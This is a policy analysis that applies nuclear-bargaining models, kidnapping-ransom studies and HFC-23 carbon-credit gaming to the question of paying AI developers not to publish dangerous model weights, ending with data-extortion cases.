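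The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the explosive material. A state can enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, or reprocess used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium. Until it can do one of these, a bomb is years away and other countries can still stop the programme. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Export controls also slow programmes. Japan, with foreign help, took eight years to bring its first centrifuge plant into operation, while Iran, under tighter controls, took seventeen.

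Once a state runs an enrichment or reprocessing plant, its threat to build a bomb is believable, and each later step shortens the time it would need. But its promise not to build one also becomes harder to make convincing. A state that could make a bomb's worth of fissile material very quickly might finish a weapon before anyone could react, so the payer will demand deep cuts to the programme as well as a pledge. The state is also less willing to agree, because a mature programme has become valuable to people inside the government. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, concludes that a state gains most when it has just begun to produce fissile material, and calls this range the "Goldilocks zone".

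A state can make its promise more believable by giving others the means to punish it. It can leave its plants above ground, where an air force could destroy them, or rely on foreign suppliers who could cut it off. Volpe's example is Japan, whose large civil reactor industry gave supplier countries a way to punish the country severely if it broke its promise.

### Three allies and Washington

South Korea made its threat too early. In the 1970s it wanted to keep American troops from leaving, and it had signed contracts with France for a reactor and a reprocessing plant but did not yet have either. In 1975 the United States told South Korea that the whole security relationship was at risk, and South Korea cancelled the French contract.

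Japan was further along. Its first home-built reactor started up in 1962, and its scientists had separated plutonium in experiments. That decade, Prime Minister Eisaku Satō sought the return of Okinawa, which the United States had governed since the Second World War. He privately linked Japan's nuclear future to the islands' return, subtly enough not to damage the alliance, and the United States returned them in 1972. Volpe counts this as a success for nuclear leverage and adds that Japan's promise to stay non-nuclear was believable because its governing coalitions came to depend on it.

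West Germany began enriching uranium in 1969 and opened a small reprocessing plant in 1971. It sought concessions in exchange for signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It made most of its demands to Moscow, and Volpe records only minor concessions from Washington.

These cases fit the theory, but there are few of them. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) tests it on South Korea, Japan and North Korea and finds the same peak in all three. But South Korea and Japan differed in more than latency. South Korea relied on American troops to deter an invasion, so a threat to withdraw them would probably have worked whatever stage its programme had reached.

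Writers also disagree about why South Korea stopped its nuclear weapons program. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on an international politics blog, lists the case as a successful purchase of restraint, while the Arms Control Association's *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* attributes the decision to American pressure. The first account suggests that threats win concessions, and the second gives other states nearly the opposite lesson.

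### Paying for potential alone

William Spaniel, a political scientist, argues that a state can win concessions without any such progress. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) models a rising state that could build nuclear weapons at a cost and a declining state that would lose bargaining power if the rising state built them. The two states bargain repeatedly, with no final round.

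In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose the two states divide benefits worth 100 a year. The rising state gets 30 without the weapon and 50 with it. Building the weapon takes a year and has a one-time cost of 60, and both states value next year's benefits at 90% of this year's. The weapon would bring the rising state an extra 20 a year from next year on, which is worth 180 today. Since this exceeds the cost of 60, the rising state would build the weapon if nobody paid it not to.

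The smallest yearly payment that prevents this is the weapon's yearly gain minus the yearly equivalent of the building cost:

payment = 20 − cost × (1 − 0.9)/0.9

| Cost of building | Smallest yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 60 | 13.3 |
| 120 | 6.7 |
| 180 or more | 0 |

If the weapon costs 60 to build, the rising state ends up with 43.3 a year without building anything. The other state keeps 56.7, compared with 50 if it faced a nuclear rival. The deal holds because each side can punish the other. The rising state can build if the payments stop, and if it builds while being paid, it spends 60 and loses the payments. The two states share the money saved by not building the weapon.

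If the weapon cost nothing to build, a deal to prevent it would save nothing. The payer would have to hand over the full 20 and would be no better off than if it faced an armed rival. Duck of Minerva draws the odd conclusion that a state hoping for payment should want the weapon to be expensive but still affordable.

Spaniel finds that the payer offers nothing in two situations. If building costs too much, the rising state will not build anyway. If the payer would find a preventive war worthwhile, the threat of attack is enough to deter the state from building. Between these extremes, the payer offers concessions at once and the rising state accepts. In his own summary, Game Theory 101's *How do negotiations convince states to give up nuclear weapons programs?*, Spaniel adds that anyone explaining why a state built a bomb must therefore explain why bargaining failed.

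Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), the abstract of a talk by Spaniel, gives one reason why states go ahead and build, which is that they expect to lose the ability to do so. A payer has no reason to keep paying a state that can no longer build, so a state that foresees this may build while it can. Secrecy is another difficulty. Duck of Minerva points out that Spaniel's model assumes nobody can build in secret, so the payer always knows whether the other side is keeping its word.

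### How a later offer spoils an earlier one

Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model bargaining in which the payer can see only part of what the other side is doing. An early version of their model appears in Coe's *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012). A state develops a weapon in two stages of random length. The payer gets occasional intelligence about whether the state is investing and which stage it has reached. Without a deal, the payer may watch until it is suspicious enough to attack, sometimes by mistake.

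In this model only war destroys anything of value, so a deal is possible only if war would otherwise be likely. A payer that would tolerate the bomb gains too little from a deal to pay the price of one. If the payer would go to war, and knows that the state has reached the final stage, the deal holds when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × W ≥ λ × S

Here λ is the chance that a cheating state finishes the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the payer detects the cheating. W is what war would cost the two sides together in each period, which is also the most the payer could offer the state and later take away. S is the bargaining power the weapon would add. The left side is the expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

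Suppose λ is 0.3, W is 10 and S is 20. If the payer has a 50% chance of detecting cheating, the penalty is 6.5 and the temptation is 6, so the deal holds. At 40%, the penalty falls to 5.8 and the deal fails. Coe calls better intelligence an unambiguous good for the payer. Most other measures can help or hurt. Lowering the cost of war, for instance, makes the threat of attack more believable but also reduces what the two sides save by avoiding it.

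In a later version, *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe predict that deals come early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but rarely in between. Early deals rely on the threat of sanctions, and late ones on the threat of immediate conflict. The 2012 model suggests why deals are rare in between. The payer can't credibly threaten war while it thinks the state is far from a bomb, and milder punishments may not outweigh the state's temptation to continue.

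Late deals are also more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building. The payer might threaten to attack a state that breaks an early agreement, but once the state is close to a bomb, both sides would rather make a new deal than fight. The state can foresee this, so the threat doesn't deter it. Coe suggests that some states may pursue weapons mainly in the hope of a larger "bribe" for stopping.

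A payer's concern for its reputation could restore the early deal. If it expects to deal with other states later, it may carry out a threat even when doing so hurts it, so that those states take its word seriously. Coe leaves open how strong this effect has to be.

Bas and Coe find support for their predictions in the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes. Volpe's account of individual programmes allows a rough separate check. Libya ran its first small group of centrifuges in 2000, had three groups by April 2002 and then packed them into boxes. It gave up the programme in December 2003, which looks like an early deal. Iran could quickly produce a bomb's worth of uranium by 2009 and reached its agreement in 2015, which looks late. Pakistan's programme was between these stages in the late 1970s and 1980s, when it asked Washington for military aid in return for restraint. It received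 the aid but still became a nuclear power.

Three cases chosen after the fact can't establish much. Coe also argues that chance strongly affects when a programme advances and when its rivals notice, so two states in the same position can end up with very different outcomes. Too few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons for this luck to average out in any test.

### Do offers reward building?

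Volpe seems to disagree with Bas and Coe about when a state does best. Volpe thinks that progress beyond the first production of bomb material brings diminishing returns, while Bas and Coe expect the more generous deals to come late. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as late. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, the late stage begins after a state masters enrichment or reprocessing, which is about when Volpe thinks it does best. Bas and Coe also describe how much the payer offers, whereas Volpe subtracts what the state must give up to be believed. A late deal could therefore be larger than an earlier one and still leave the state with less.

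Their theories have different implications for moral hazard. If Bas and Coe are right, a state has a reason to continue even after it receives a reasonable offer, because a better one may follow. If Volpe is right, a state has a reason to reach the threshold and then stop. He also notes that states rarely acquire this technology only to bargain with it, although they can later bargain with a plant they built for other reasons.

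Advance building gains a state least in Spaniel's model. Suppose the state in the earlier example spends 30 of the 60 before negotiating. The remaining cost falls to 30, and the smallest payment rises from 13.3 to 16.7 a year. The extra 3.3 a year, starting next year, is worth 30 today, the same amount the state spent, so building only to bargain gains it nothing. But if the plant also generates electricity or treats nuclear waste, the state would have paid for part of it anyway and gets the added leverage at no extra cost.

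The payer's reliability also matters. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute's paper on Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran, argues that the current system rewards states that pursue nuclear weapons and endangers those that comply. Ukraine gave up the warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia later invaded it. Libya's leader was overthrown and killed in 2011, after a NATO bombing campaign. A state aware of this history may want a larger payment before it stops pursuing weapons, or may decide that no payment is worth the risk.

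### What counts as partly built for a model

Coe expects the same problems with any new military technology that spreads, and gives firearms as an older example. For AI models, the closest equivalent to South Korea's French contracts is a training plan. A company might announce that it will train a model with dangerous hacking skills and publish the weights unless someone pays. The potential payer could wait to see whether the company can train such a model, or could try to block its access to chips and cloud computing. Announcing a plan takes little effort, so the announcement alone is weak evidence that the company can carry it out.

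A developer that has published a slightly weaker model and has the computing power to train the next one is in a stronger position, the closest match to Volpe's peak. It has shown that it can do the work, but the dangerous weights do not exist yet, so it can offer not to start a training run, or to leave out the training that would teach the model to attack networks. A payer could check some of this by watching the developer's use of large computing clusters.

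A trained but unreleased model looks partly built only because the public does not have it. The developer has finished the difficult and expensive part, and uploading the files takes very little time. On Volpe's scale, the model is past the peak of bargaining leverage, where the threat is very strong but a promise not to release is hard to make convincing. The developer cannot back up that promise as a state with a nuclear program can, by leaving a plant exposed to attack or shipping material abroad.

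In Bas and Coe's condition, λ is 1 for a developer with a finished model, because an upload will almost certainly succeed. The detection term then disappears, leaving W ≥ S. The payer will notice a public release at once, but by then it can only punish the developer. Monitoring therefore helps mainly before training ends. After that, restraint depends on whether the developer would lose more from cancelled payments and sanctions than it would gain by publishing.

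If Bas and Coe are right about late offers, the payer has a problem. A developer that expects to earn more for withholding a finished model than for promising not to train it will finish the model first. Late nuclear deals are backed by the threat of immediate conflict, but a government is very unlikely to attack a French or Chinese company's data centre to stop it publishing a model. The government would therefore pay the higher price and have only weaker punishments available.

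### Why publishing uses up the threat

A state that builds a bomb keeps it, and the bomb continues to deter enemies and strengthen the state's position in later negotiations. This is why the rising state in Spaniel's model receives more in every later year. A developer that publishes its weights gives the capability to everyone, including the payer's enemies and its own competitors, so it can no longer be paid to withhold the weights. It keeps only the release value, C, and any reputation it has gained for carrying out its threats.

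Threatening to publish is therefore closer to threatening to use a nuclear weapon than to build one. Volpe explains that a state threatening to use a weapon has the last chance to avoid disaster, so others may doubt that it will go through with it. A state that steadily enriches uranium passes that chance to the other side, which must act before the bomb is ready. When a developer has finished weights, nothing happens until it chooses to publish them, so the payer has to judge whether it would.

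Weights also differ from bombs in that the payer's loss can be much greater than the holder's gain, which makes payment more attractive. In the nuclear models, one side gains the bargaining power that the other loses, so a deal has to save something else, such as the cost of building or of war. With the earlier figures of 10 for C and 100 for E, a deal over weights can leave both sides better off even though uploading costs nothing and nobody would go to war.

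The threat also expires once another developer publishes an equally capable model. The payer then has no reason to keep paying, and the holder knows this. Suppose C is 10 today and falls evenly to zero over four months as rivals catch up. Ignoring the time value of money, the payer would have to offer at least 2.5 in the first month, because the holder loses that much by waiting. Promising 10 in the fifth month would not work, since the holder would expect the payer to break the promise. The total cost is low compared with a nuclear deal, in which the payer may have to pay every year for as long as the other state could build a weapon.

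### Holders who need no bluff

Volpe's account of threats applies most directly to a closed developer, which would lose money by publishing and so has to make its threat believable. It might give the weights to someone else with instructions to publish them on a certain date, or make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Such steps cost money or lose the company goodwill, and could make its promise to stop once paid less convincing.

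Moonshot and DeepSeek don't need to build up a threat or even mention one, because their record already gives a payer good reason to expect another release. A payer could approach them first. Their leverage comes from the value of publishing, as it does in Harstad's game when the payer is free to delay.

These developers have difficulty making a credible promise not to publish. After being paid, a closed developer returns to its normal business of selling access, but an open developer still has every commercial reason to publish and will face the same choice with its next model. It will hold back only while the payments are worth more to it than the release. But the payer can at least estimate how much it should have to pay, because publishing has commercial value whether or not anyone is paying the developer to hold back.

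## Whether paying one holder creates more claimants

Once a payer has paid one developer, others can guess what their own restraint might be worth, an effect that Harstad's game leaves out. A payment could lead someone to build a dangerous model they would not otherwise have built, or lead a laboratory that already has one to threaten to publish it.

### Building a model for the payment

An actor gains from building a releasable model in the hope of payment when

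chance of payment × price > cost of building − what the model would earn anyway

Suppose a model costs $100 million to build and would earn $80 million from customers. Nobody would build it for that revenue alone. But if holders are typically paid $300 million not to release weights, and an actor thinks it has a 10% chance of getting that much, its expected payment is $30 million. That exceeds the $20 million shortfall, so the actor builds the model. Any chance above about 6.7% would be enough.

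This calculation treats the whole price as a gain, which is right only if none of the $80 million depends on publishing the weights. If $30 million did, the actor would give up that sum by accepting the payment, so its net gain would be $270 million. A 10% chance of that gain is worth $27 million, which is still enough to justify building the model. The incentive therefore comes only from the rent, the part of the payment above what the actor would earn by releasing the weights. An offer of only $30 million would give this actor no reason to build.

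A payment creates new builders only among actors who would otherwise lose money on a model, and only if the expected payment exceeds that loss. A company would build a profitable model anyway, while one whose model would earn nothing would need at least a 33% chance of being paid to break even.

A laboratory with a finished, closed model has already spent the money to build it. It can become a claimant just by announcing that it may publish the weights, and it loses only some goodwill unless it has to carry out the threat. Building a model is much more expensive, so a first payment would probably attract claims from existing laboratories before it attracted new builders.

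Each additional claimant lowers the others' chance of payment. Suppose the payer would give $300 million to one holder, picked at random. If each actor would lose $20 million on its model before any payment, actors would keep entering until there were 15 of them, because a one-in-15 chance of $300 million is worth $20 million. Their combined losses before the payment would be $300 million, equal to the payment.

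A payer gains very little by paying one holder out of 15, since any of the others could publish. It has to pay all of them or none, and paying all of them at $300 million each would cost $4.5 billion. If their combined restraint would avoid $3 billion of harm, paying is worthwhile only when there are ten holders or fewer. An eleventh claimant could end the payments for everyone, so a sensible developer would check how many rivals it has before building a model to claim payment. This limits the number of claimants, but the payer may spend a great deal before reaching that limit.

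### Cheaper training and copying

As training costs fall, the prospect of payment can lead more actors to build models. A company whose model would cost $100 million and earn $40 million has a shortfall of $60 million, which an expected payment of $30 million wouldn't cover. If the cost drops to $60 million, the shortfall is only $20 million, so the same expected payment covers it and the company builds. The effect is weaker if lower training costs also attract competitors who reduce what each model earns.

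Distillation lowers the cost further, because the follower buys access to a stronger model and trains on its answers instead of working everything out for itself. A payment for keeping weights private doesn't prevent this, because the laboratory can still sell access and its customers can still train on its model's answers.

The gap between open and closed models suggests how soon other developers could catch up. By the estimates given earlier, it had narrowed to four to seven months in hacking by July 2026 but widened slightly in general ability, to about four months. It could widen further if American laboratories get better at blocking distillation, which would reduce the number of claimants.

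The price also falls when other developers can catch up sooner. In the earlier example, an equal model was four months away and the harm avoided was $200 million. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and the holder would gain almost nothing from release, the price is about $100 million. If the next model is only two months away, the price is about $50 million. Whether cheap copying produces more claimants depends on whether the cost of entry falls faster than the payment.

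### Refusing now to prevent later demands

Actors have to guess how likely they are to be paid, and the payer's record is the obvious guide. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes an early model in which terrorists use a government's past concessions to judge what it is likely to concede next. A payer might therefore refuse one holder to lower the expectations of the next.

In the earlier example, a release costs the payer 100 and a deal costs 55, so refusing costs 45 more than paying. Suppose a payment today would attract two later claimants, and the payer would pay each of them 55. A refusal that deterred both would save 110. If the later payments are not discounted, refusing is worthwhile when it has more than about a 41% chance of deterring both claimants.

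That chance depends on whether anyone believes the payer will keep refusing. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit in advance to not negotiating with hostage-takers. In its game, the government first decides how much to spend on making abductions fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack, based on their chances of capturing someone and of winning concessions. If they capture a hostage, the government either concedes or refuses.

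According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge never to negotiate with terrorists works only if four conditions hold. The terrorists must believe the pledge, and concessions must be all they stand to gain from an abduction. The government must know in advance how much it will lose by refusing, and it must spend enough on protection to make abductions fail. They doubt that any of these conditions holds in practice.

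A government that pledges not to concede to hostage-takers can't foresee who the hostage will be. If terrorists capture someone important enough, refusing may be worse for the government than conceding, and it will regret the pledge. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the government wants to announce it beforehand and break it later. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of Americans in 1985 and 1986 despite its stated policy, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974.

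A payer that vowed never to pay for unreleased weights would have the same problem. Developers would believe the vow for a model that could do modest harm but doubt it for one that could help start an epidemic, so they might learn that they need a very dangerous model to get paid. Sandler and Arce conclude that a government has to limit its own freedom to concede, for instance through a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for giving in. A later section discusses laws against paying.

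Refusing to pay does not deter commercial publishers such as Moonshot, which would release their models whether or not anyone paid them. It can deter only an actor that depends on the payment, such as a company that would otherwise lose money on the model, or a closed laboratory that would rather not publish.

### Do ransoms lead to more kidnapping?

Researchers disagree about whether government concessions to kidnappers lead to more abductions. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, found that they do. Across the groups of countries they studied, kidnappers' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013 and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

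*Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins 2018) describes a study that compared three groups of countries. The first was the United States and Britain, which say they never pay, the second was the rest of the European Union, and the third was ten countries whose governments reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Canada. The study used a changepoint model, which treats abductions as random events that happen at some average rate and estimates when that rate shifted. The table gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won concessions, whoever made them.

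| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| Britain | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other EU countries | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Jenkins reports that Brandt and colleagues concluded that concessions raised the median rate of kidnappings by 80% for the other EU countries after 2006 and by 72% for the ten reported payers after 2008. They also estimated that the United States and Britain avoided an 87% increase by refusing to make concessions.

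These numbers are less decisive than they look. Eight of the ten reported payers are also EU members, so two of the three groups largely overlap. Kidnappers won concessions in about a quarter of cases even in the countries that reportedly pay, so the comparison is between governments that concede fairly rarely and others that do so even less often. The method also relies on timing, and something else could have made kidnapping easier and more profitable in the same years. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier targets than Americans or Britons.

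Jenkins, who began studying hostage cases for the RAND Corporation in the 1970s, thinks there is little historical evidence that refusing to pay deters kidnappers. The United States adopted its policy of refusal in 1973, and he finds no noticeable decline in kidnappings of Americans since. A terrorism database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016, about eight a year. With so few cases, a modest effect would be hard to see.

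The American policy was also never a complete refusal, since it bound the government but let families and employers pay. Unidentified kidnappers took 118 of the 356, and Jenkins thinks they were mostly criminal gangs after cash. Such a gang does not care whether the money comes from the State Department or an oil company. Similarly, an American refusal to pay developers would achieve little if another government or a group of software companies were willing to pay instead.

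New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counts 1,185 Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. The largest groups were 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French and 137 British. The policy group found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. It argues that abductions follow instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. But the totals don't account for how many citizens of each country were within the kidnappers' reach. If far more Americans than Italians were living or working in dangerous places, an American could have been much less likely to be kidnapped despite the higher American total.

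The two sets of findings may be compatible, because Brandt and colleagues tracked whether abductions increased after kidnappers won concessions, while New America compared nationalities. If kidnappers take whichever foreigner they find, a French ransom may encourage them to take more hostages of every nationality, so the French wouldn't stand out in the totals. Jenkins cites another study of jihadist groups, by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, that found little sign of kidnappers choosing victims by nationality. Loertscher and Milton accepted that ransoms might still encourage groups to expand in general. In that case, concessions by one country would lead to ransom demands on others, and refusing to pay would do little to protect a country's own citizens.

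The harm to hostages from refusing to pay is clearer. In New America's data, jihadist groups freed 81% of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, compared with 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Jenkins suspects that the groups' particular hostility to the United States explains some of the difference, but he accepts that policy probably affects what happens to hostages after capture.

### How kidnappers learned from earlier deals

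Individual cases show more clearly who learned from concessions. In September 1969, Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the American ambassador and obtained the release of 15 prisoners. Other kidnappings followed within 15 months. The government freed 40 prisoners in exchange for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador. Jenkins argues that the government invited further attempts by showing that it would comply. Nearly all the claimants were guerrillas who already opposed the government, so the concessions gave existing opponents a tactic rather than creating new opponents.

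Argentina's government refused to bargain, so guerrillas there targeted companies instead. They first demanded food for the poor, which one company provided, and later demanded cash. Within a few years, their ransom demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. After hearing of large ransoms, ordinary criminals in various countries began kidnapping too, sometimes pretending to be terrorists to gain leverage. These criminals most closely match the actor in the entry condition, who starts because someone else got paid.

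In the 1790s, Congress sent $1 million to free ships and crews that pirates from Algiers had captured. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a gang from Tripoli then demanded payment too, and pirates seized another 700 Americans over the next 20 years. Piracy on that coast was already centuries old, so at most Algiers's neighbours learned from the payment that Americans would pay.

Keeping a payment secret may not stop it from attracting more claimants. When guerrillas kidnapped the British ambassador to Uruguay in 1971, the Uruguayan government refused to release prisoners in exchange for him. His release eight months later looked like a success for refusal, but in 2002 a British newspaper reported that someone had secretly paid £42,000. Jenkins notes that some terrorists have assumed that even real escapes and rescues concealed a deal. Similarly, if a government refused to pay one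 developer, others might not believe it.

Kidnappings ended in Brazil, Uruguay and Argentina when governments destroyed the groups responsible, often with torture and death squads. Brazil had made concessions and the other two had officially refused, so Jenkins concludes that catching kidnappers matters more than the policy on concessions. A government can't use this method against a foreign developer that is breaking no law, but it could lawfully pursue someone who stole weights and demanded a ransom, because theft and blackmail are crimes in most places.

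### Plants that made more gas to be paid for destroying it

The best evidence about businesses comes from a scheme to cut pollution. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which traps about 11,700 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), factories in developing countries could install equipment to burn this gas and earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided, or 11,700 credits for each tonne of HFC-23. They sold the credits to polluters in richer countries.

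The credits were worth far more than the cost of burning the gas. River Resource Hub's *Kyoto's Carbon Offsetting Moves from Tragedy to Farce*, an article by a campaign group, puts their price at around $140,000 for each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, or 70 times the cost, which implies a cost of about $2,000. Figures from another campaign group, EIA (2010), imply a price of about $89,000 a tonne, which would still be over 40 times the cost.

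A factory can change how much waste it makes. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects from the Clean Development Mechanism* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) reports that HFC-23 can exceed 4% of refrigerant output, but that American factories cut it to between 1.5% and 3% by improving their processes. A factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year would produce 150 tonnes of HFC-23 at a waste rate of 1.5% and 300 tonnes at 3%. If it were paid $89,000 for each tonne it burned, the less efficient process would earn it about $13 million more a year, and burning the extra gas would cost about $300,000.

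Factories seem to have responded to the credits. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, analysed data from registered projects and found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Their refrigerant output also seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of paid and unpaid factories would be, because the same factories behaved differently as their eligibility changed.

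Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, studied a related scheme in Russia that also covered SF6, another powerful greenhouse gas. They found that factories there sharply increased their output of both waste gases. The Russian projects had quite different rules, so the two studies together suggest that the problem was not limited to one badly drafted rule.

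The scheme as a whole may have done less damage than this suggests. Munnings and colleagues estimated that 12 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 had little effect on net emissions on average. The rules gave some factories credits for reductions that were not real, but cautious baselines meant that other reductions earned nothing, and the two errors nearly cancelled out. The rules also generally became stricter over time. This estimate doesn't contradict Schneider's finding that factories manipulated their output, but it suggests that careful rules can offset much of the harm.

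### Why the board could not refuse

Munnings and colleagues set aside the possibility that a company might act strategically to get credits. Calel (2011) examines this possibility in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* and argues that better baselines would not solve the problem. In Calel's game, a developer decides whether to build a factory that would not be worthwhile without credits, and the CDM's Executive Board then decides whether to issue the credits.

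Suppose the developer could earn 10 by using its money elsewhere, without polluting. The factory would earn 8 and do 100 of harm. Equipment costing 5 would cut the harm to 2, and the credits for installing it are worth 20. With the credits, the factory earns 8 + 20 − 5 = 23.

The board doesn't want the developer to build the factory, and might announce that it won't issue credits for it. But once the factory exists, refusing leaves 100 of harm and issuing leaves only 2, so the board issues the credits. The developer foresees this and builds. The board has made the best choice available by then, but the world is worse off than if the scheme had never existed.

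Calel argues that repeating the game doesn't help the board. A few refusals would be worthwhile only if they deterred later developers from building, but developers do best by always building and waiting for the board to give in. This depends on developers being sure that the board would rather pay than refuse. If they thought it might prefer to refuse, some early refusals could deter them, as in the reputation argument.

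The game carries over easily to AI models. A laboratory that trains a dangerous model only because it hopes for payment puts the payer in the board's position, since after training the payer would rather pay than see the weights published. Even after a successful deal, someone could steal the private model, and this risk corresponds to the 2 units of harm that remain. Calel's main remedy is to ensure the board can commit to withholding credits. The alternative, which Schneider also proposed, is to pay for such reductions directly through an international fund. Neither requires the payer to guess what the developer would otherwise have done.

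Payment schemes can also give participants a stake in keeping them going. EIA reports that the World Bank had been involved in buying almost 129 million HFC-23 credits, worth about €775 million. Five days after the board asked for an investigation into whether factories could influence their waste rates, the bank published its view of the controversy without disclosing those purchases.

### Which case is closer to AI developers

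For most developers, the HFC-23 case is a closer match than kidnapping. Refrigerant factories had customers and would mostly have existed without the credits, just as Moonshot and Alibaba build models to win users and sell cloud services. A kidnapper usually has much less use for a hostage if nobody responds. Paying a business that already makes money has little effect on whether it exists but can change what it produces. An AI developer might train its models to be better at attacking networks, since that is what the payer is worried about.

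Munnings and colleagues describe two ways factories can exploit such a scheme. First, factories can pollute more while the regulator is setting the baseline. Similarly, a developer could publish several models, or publicly promise to, shortly before the payer assessed what it would do without payment. Second, factories that already pollute less than the regulator thinks can join first, because they earn credits without changing anything. Alibaba, which kept its newest flagship model closed without being paid, could likewise have asked to be paid for doing so.

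The comparison is imperfect. A factory's waste rate varies by only a few percentage points and an inspector can measure it, whereas a developer may be able to make a model much more dangerous, and testers may disagree about how dangerous it is. But the carbon market set the price of HFC-23 credits without regard to the cost of burning the gas. A payer that negotiates with each developer could keep the price close to the release value, leaving much less profit in making the problem worse.

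Kidnapping is the better comparison for someone who stole weights and for a closed laboratory that threatens to publish its weights even though it would lose money by doing so. Like kidnappers, they want concessions, and paying them shows others that the method works. States are harder to classify because they may build models for many reasons and still learn from what other states received. Some fear this happened after the 1994 deal with North Korea, which a later section examines.

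It is also much easier to become a claimant with a model than with a factory. A company that wanted HFC-23 credits needed a refrigerant plant and, according to Munnings and colleagues, about $13.6 million for equipment to burn the gas. A laboratory that already has a closed model needs neither, so a payer that treated every laboratory able to publish its model as a possible seller would have many claimants before anyone built a new one. A cut-off date for eligibility, which a later section covers, would exclude new builders but not these laboratories.

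## Paying a holder who keeps a copy

A developer that accepts a restraint payment gives only a promise in return. The buyer in Harstad's sales model takes over the forest, but a payer can't take over weights in the same way, because the developer could keep a copy that works exactly as well as the original.

If the developer agreed to delete the weights, an inspector could watch it erase files from particular machines but could not show that no engineer, cloud provider or thief had another copy. The developer would also still have its training code and data, so it could train a similar model again for the cost of the computing. Most developers would refuse to delete their weights anyway, because they want to keep selling access.

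The promise can fail in three ways. The developer can ask for more money for the same model. It can keep its word about that model and then ask for money for the next one. Or someone else who has a copy can publish it, whatever the developer does.

Repeated demands for the same model can turn a good deal into a loss. In the earlier example, the price is 55 and the harm is 100. When another demand arrives, the payer has already spent the first 55 and faces the same choice as before, so it pays again. If each payment leads to another demand with probability r, the payer should expect to spend 55/(1 − r) in total. That exceeds 100 once r is above 45%, so a payer that expects a higher r should refuse the first demand. If the price falls by a fifth before each new demand because rivals are catching up, the limit rises to about 56%.

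A developer's next model can make a deal to withhold the previous one worthless. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and the stronger K3.1 Pro on November 4. If a government had paid Moonshot to withhold only K3, Moonshot could still have published K3.1 Pro without breaking the deal. A useful deal would have to cover every model above some level of ability, including slightly retrained versions of the old one, so the payer would be agreeing to pay for withholding models that nobody has built yet.

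### What buyers of silence have received

The closest existing market is data extortion, in which criminals steal files and charge the owners not to publish them. The thief keeps a copy after the victim pays.

LockBit was a gang that locked or stole companies' files and demanded ransoms. When law enforcement agencies took it down in February 2024, they discovered that it had kept victims' data after promising to delete it. According to *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), a report by Coveware, a firm that handles such cases for victims, many lawyers and specialists had recommended payment because they thought LockBit had a strong financial reason to keep its word. They may have been right that it had a reason not to publish the files after payment, since victims would have noticed and it would have lost later ransoms. But victims could not see whether it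 had deleted the files, so it could keep them without that risk.

A payer of AI developers has an advantage here, because it mainly wants them not to release the weights, and anyone can check whether they have kept that promise. But keeping a copy lets the holder make another demand, as happened to PowerSchool, whose software holds student records for schools across North America. Hackers stole some of those records in December 2024. According to Whiteboard Advisors, the company paid them an undisclosed sum, and they sent a video of themselves erasing part of the data. In a statement to Education Week (2025), PowerSchool acknowledged that there had always been a risk that the hackers would not delete the data.

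In May 2025, school districts also began receiving ransom demands. Toronto's school board said that the data "was not destroyed", according to CPO Magazine. PowerSchool told reporters that the senders had contacted only four districts, and it believed they were using the December data, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The board described the sender only as "a threat actor", so the sender could be the original thieves asking again or someone else with a copy.

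The new demands went to the schools, which also stood to lose from publication and had not yet paid. A developer paid by the US government could similarly seek payment from the European Union or a group of banks. An agreement with one government would not prevent this unless it barred the developer from taking payment from anyone else to withhold the same weights.

A June 2026 case looks more clearly like a leak to someone else. The group Icarus stole millions of sales records belonging to customers of the software company Klue. Coveware reports that, after someone apparently paid for deletion, a separate criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the victims' names.

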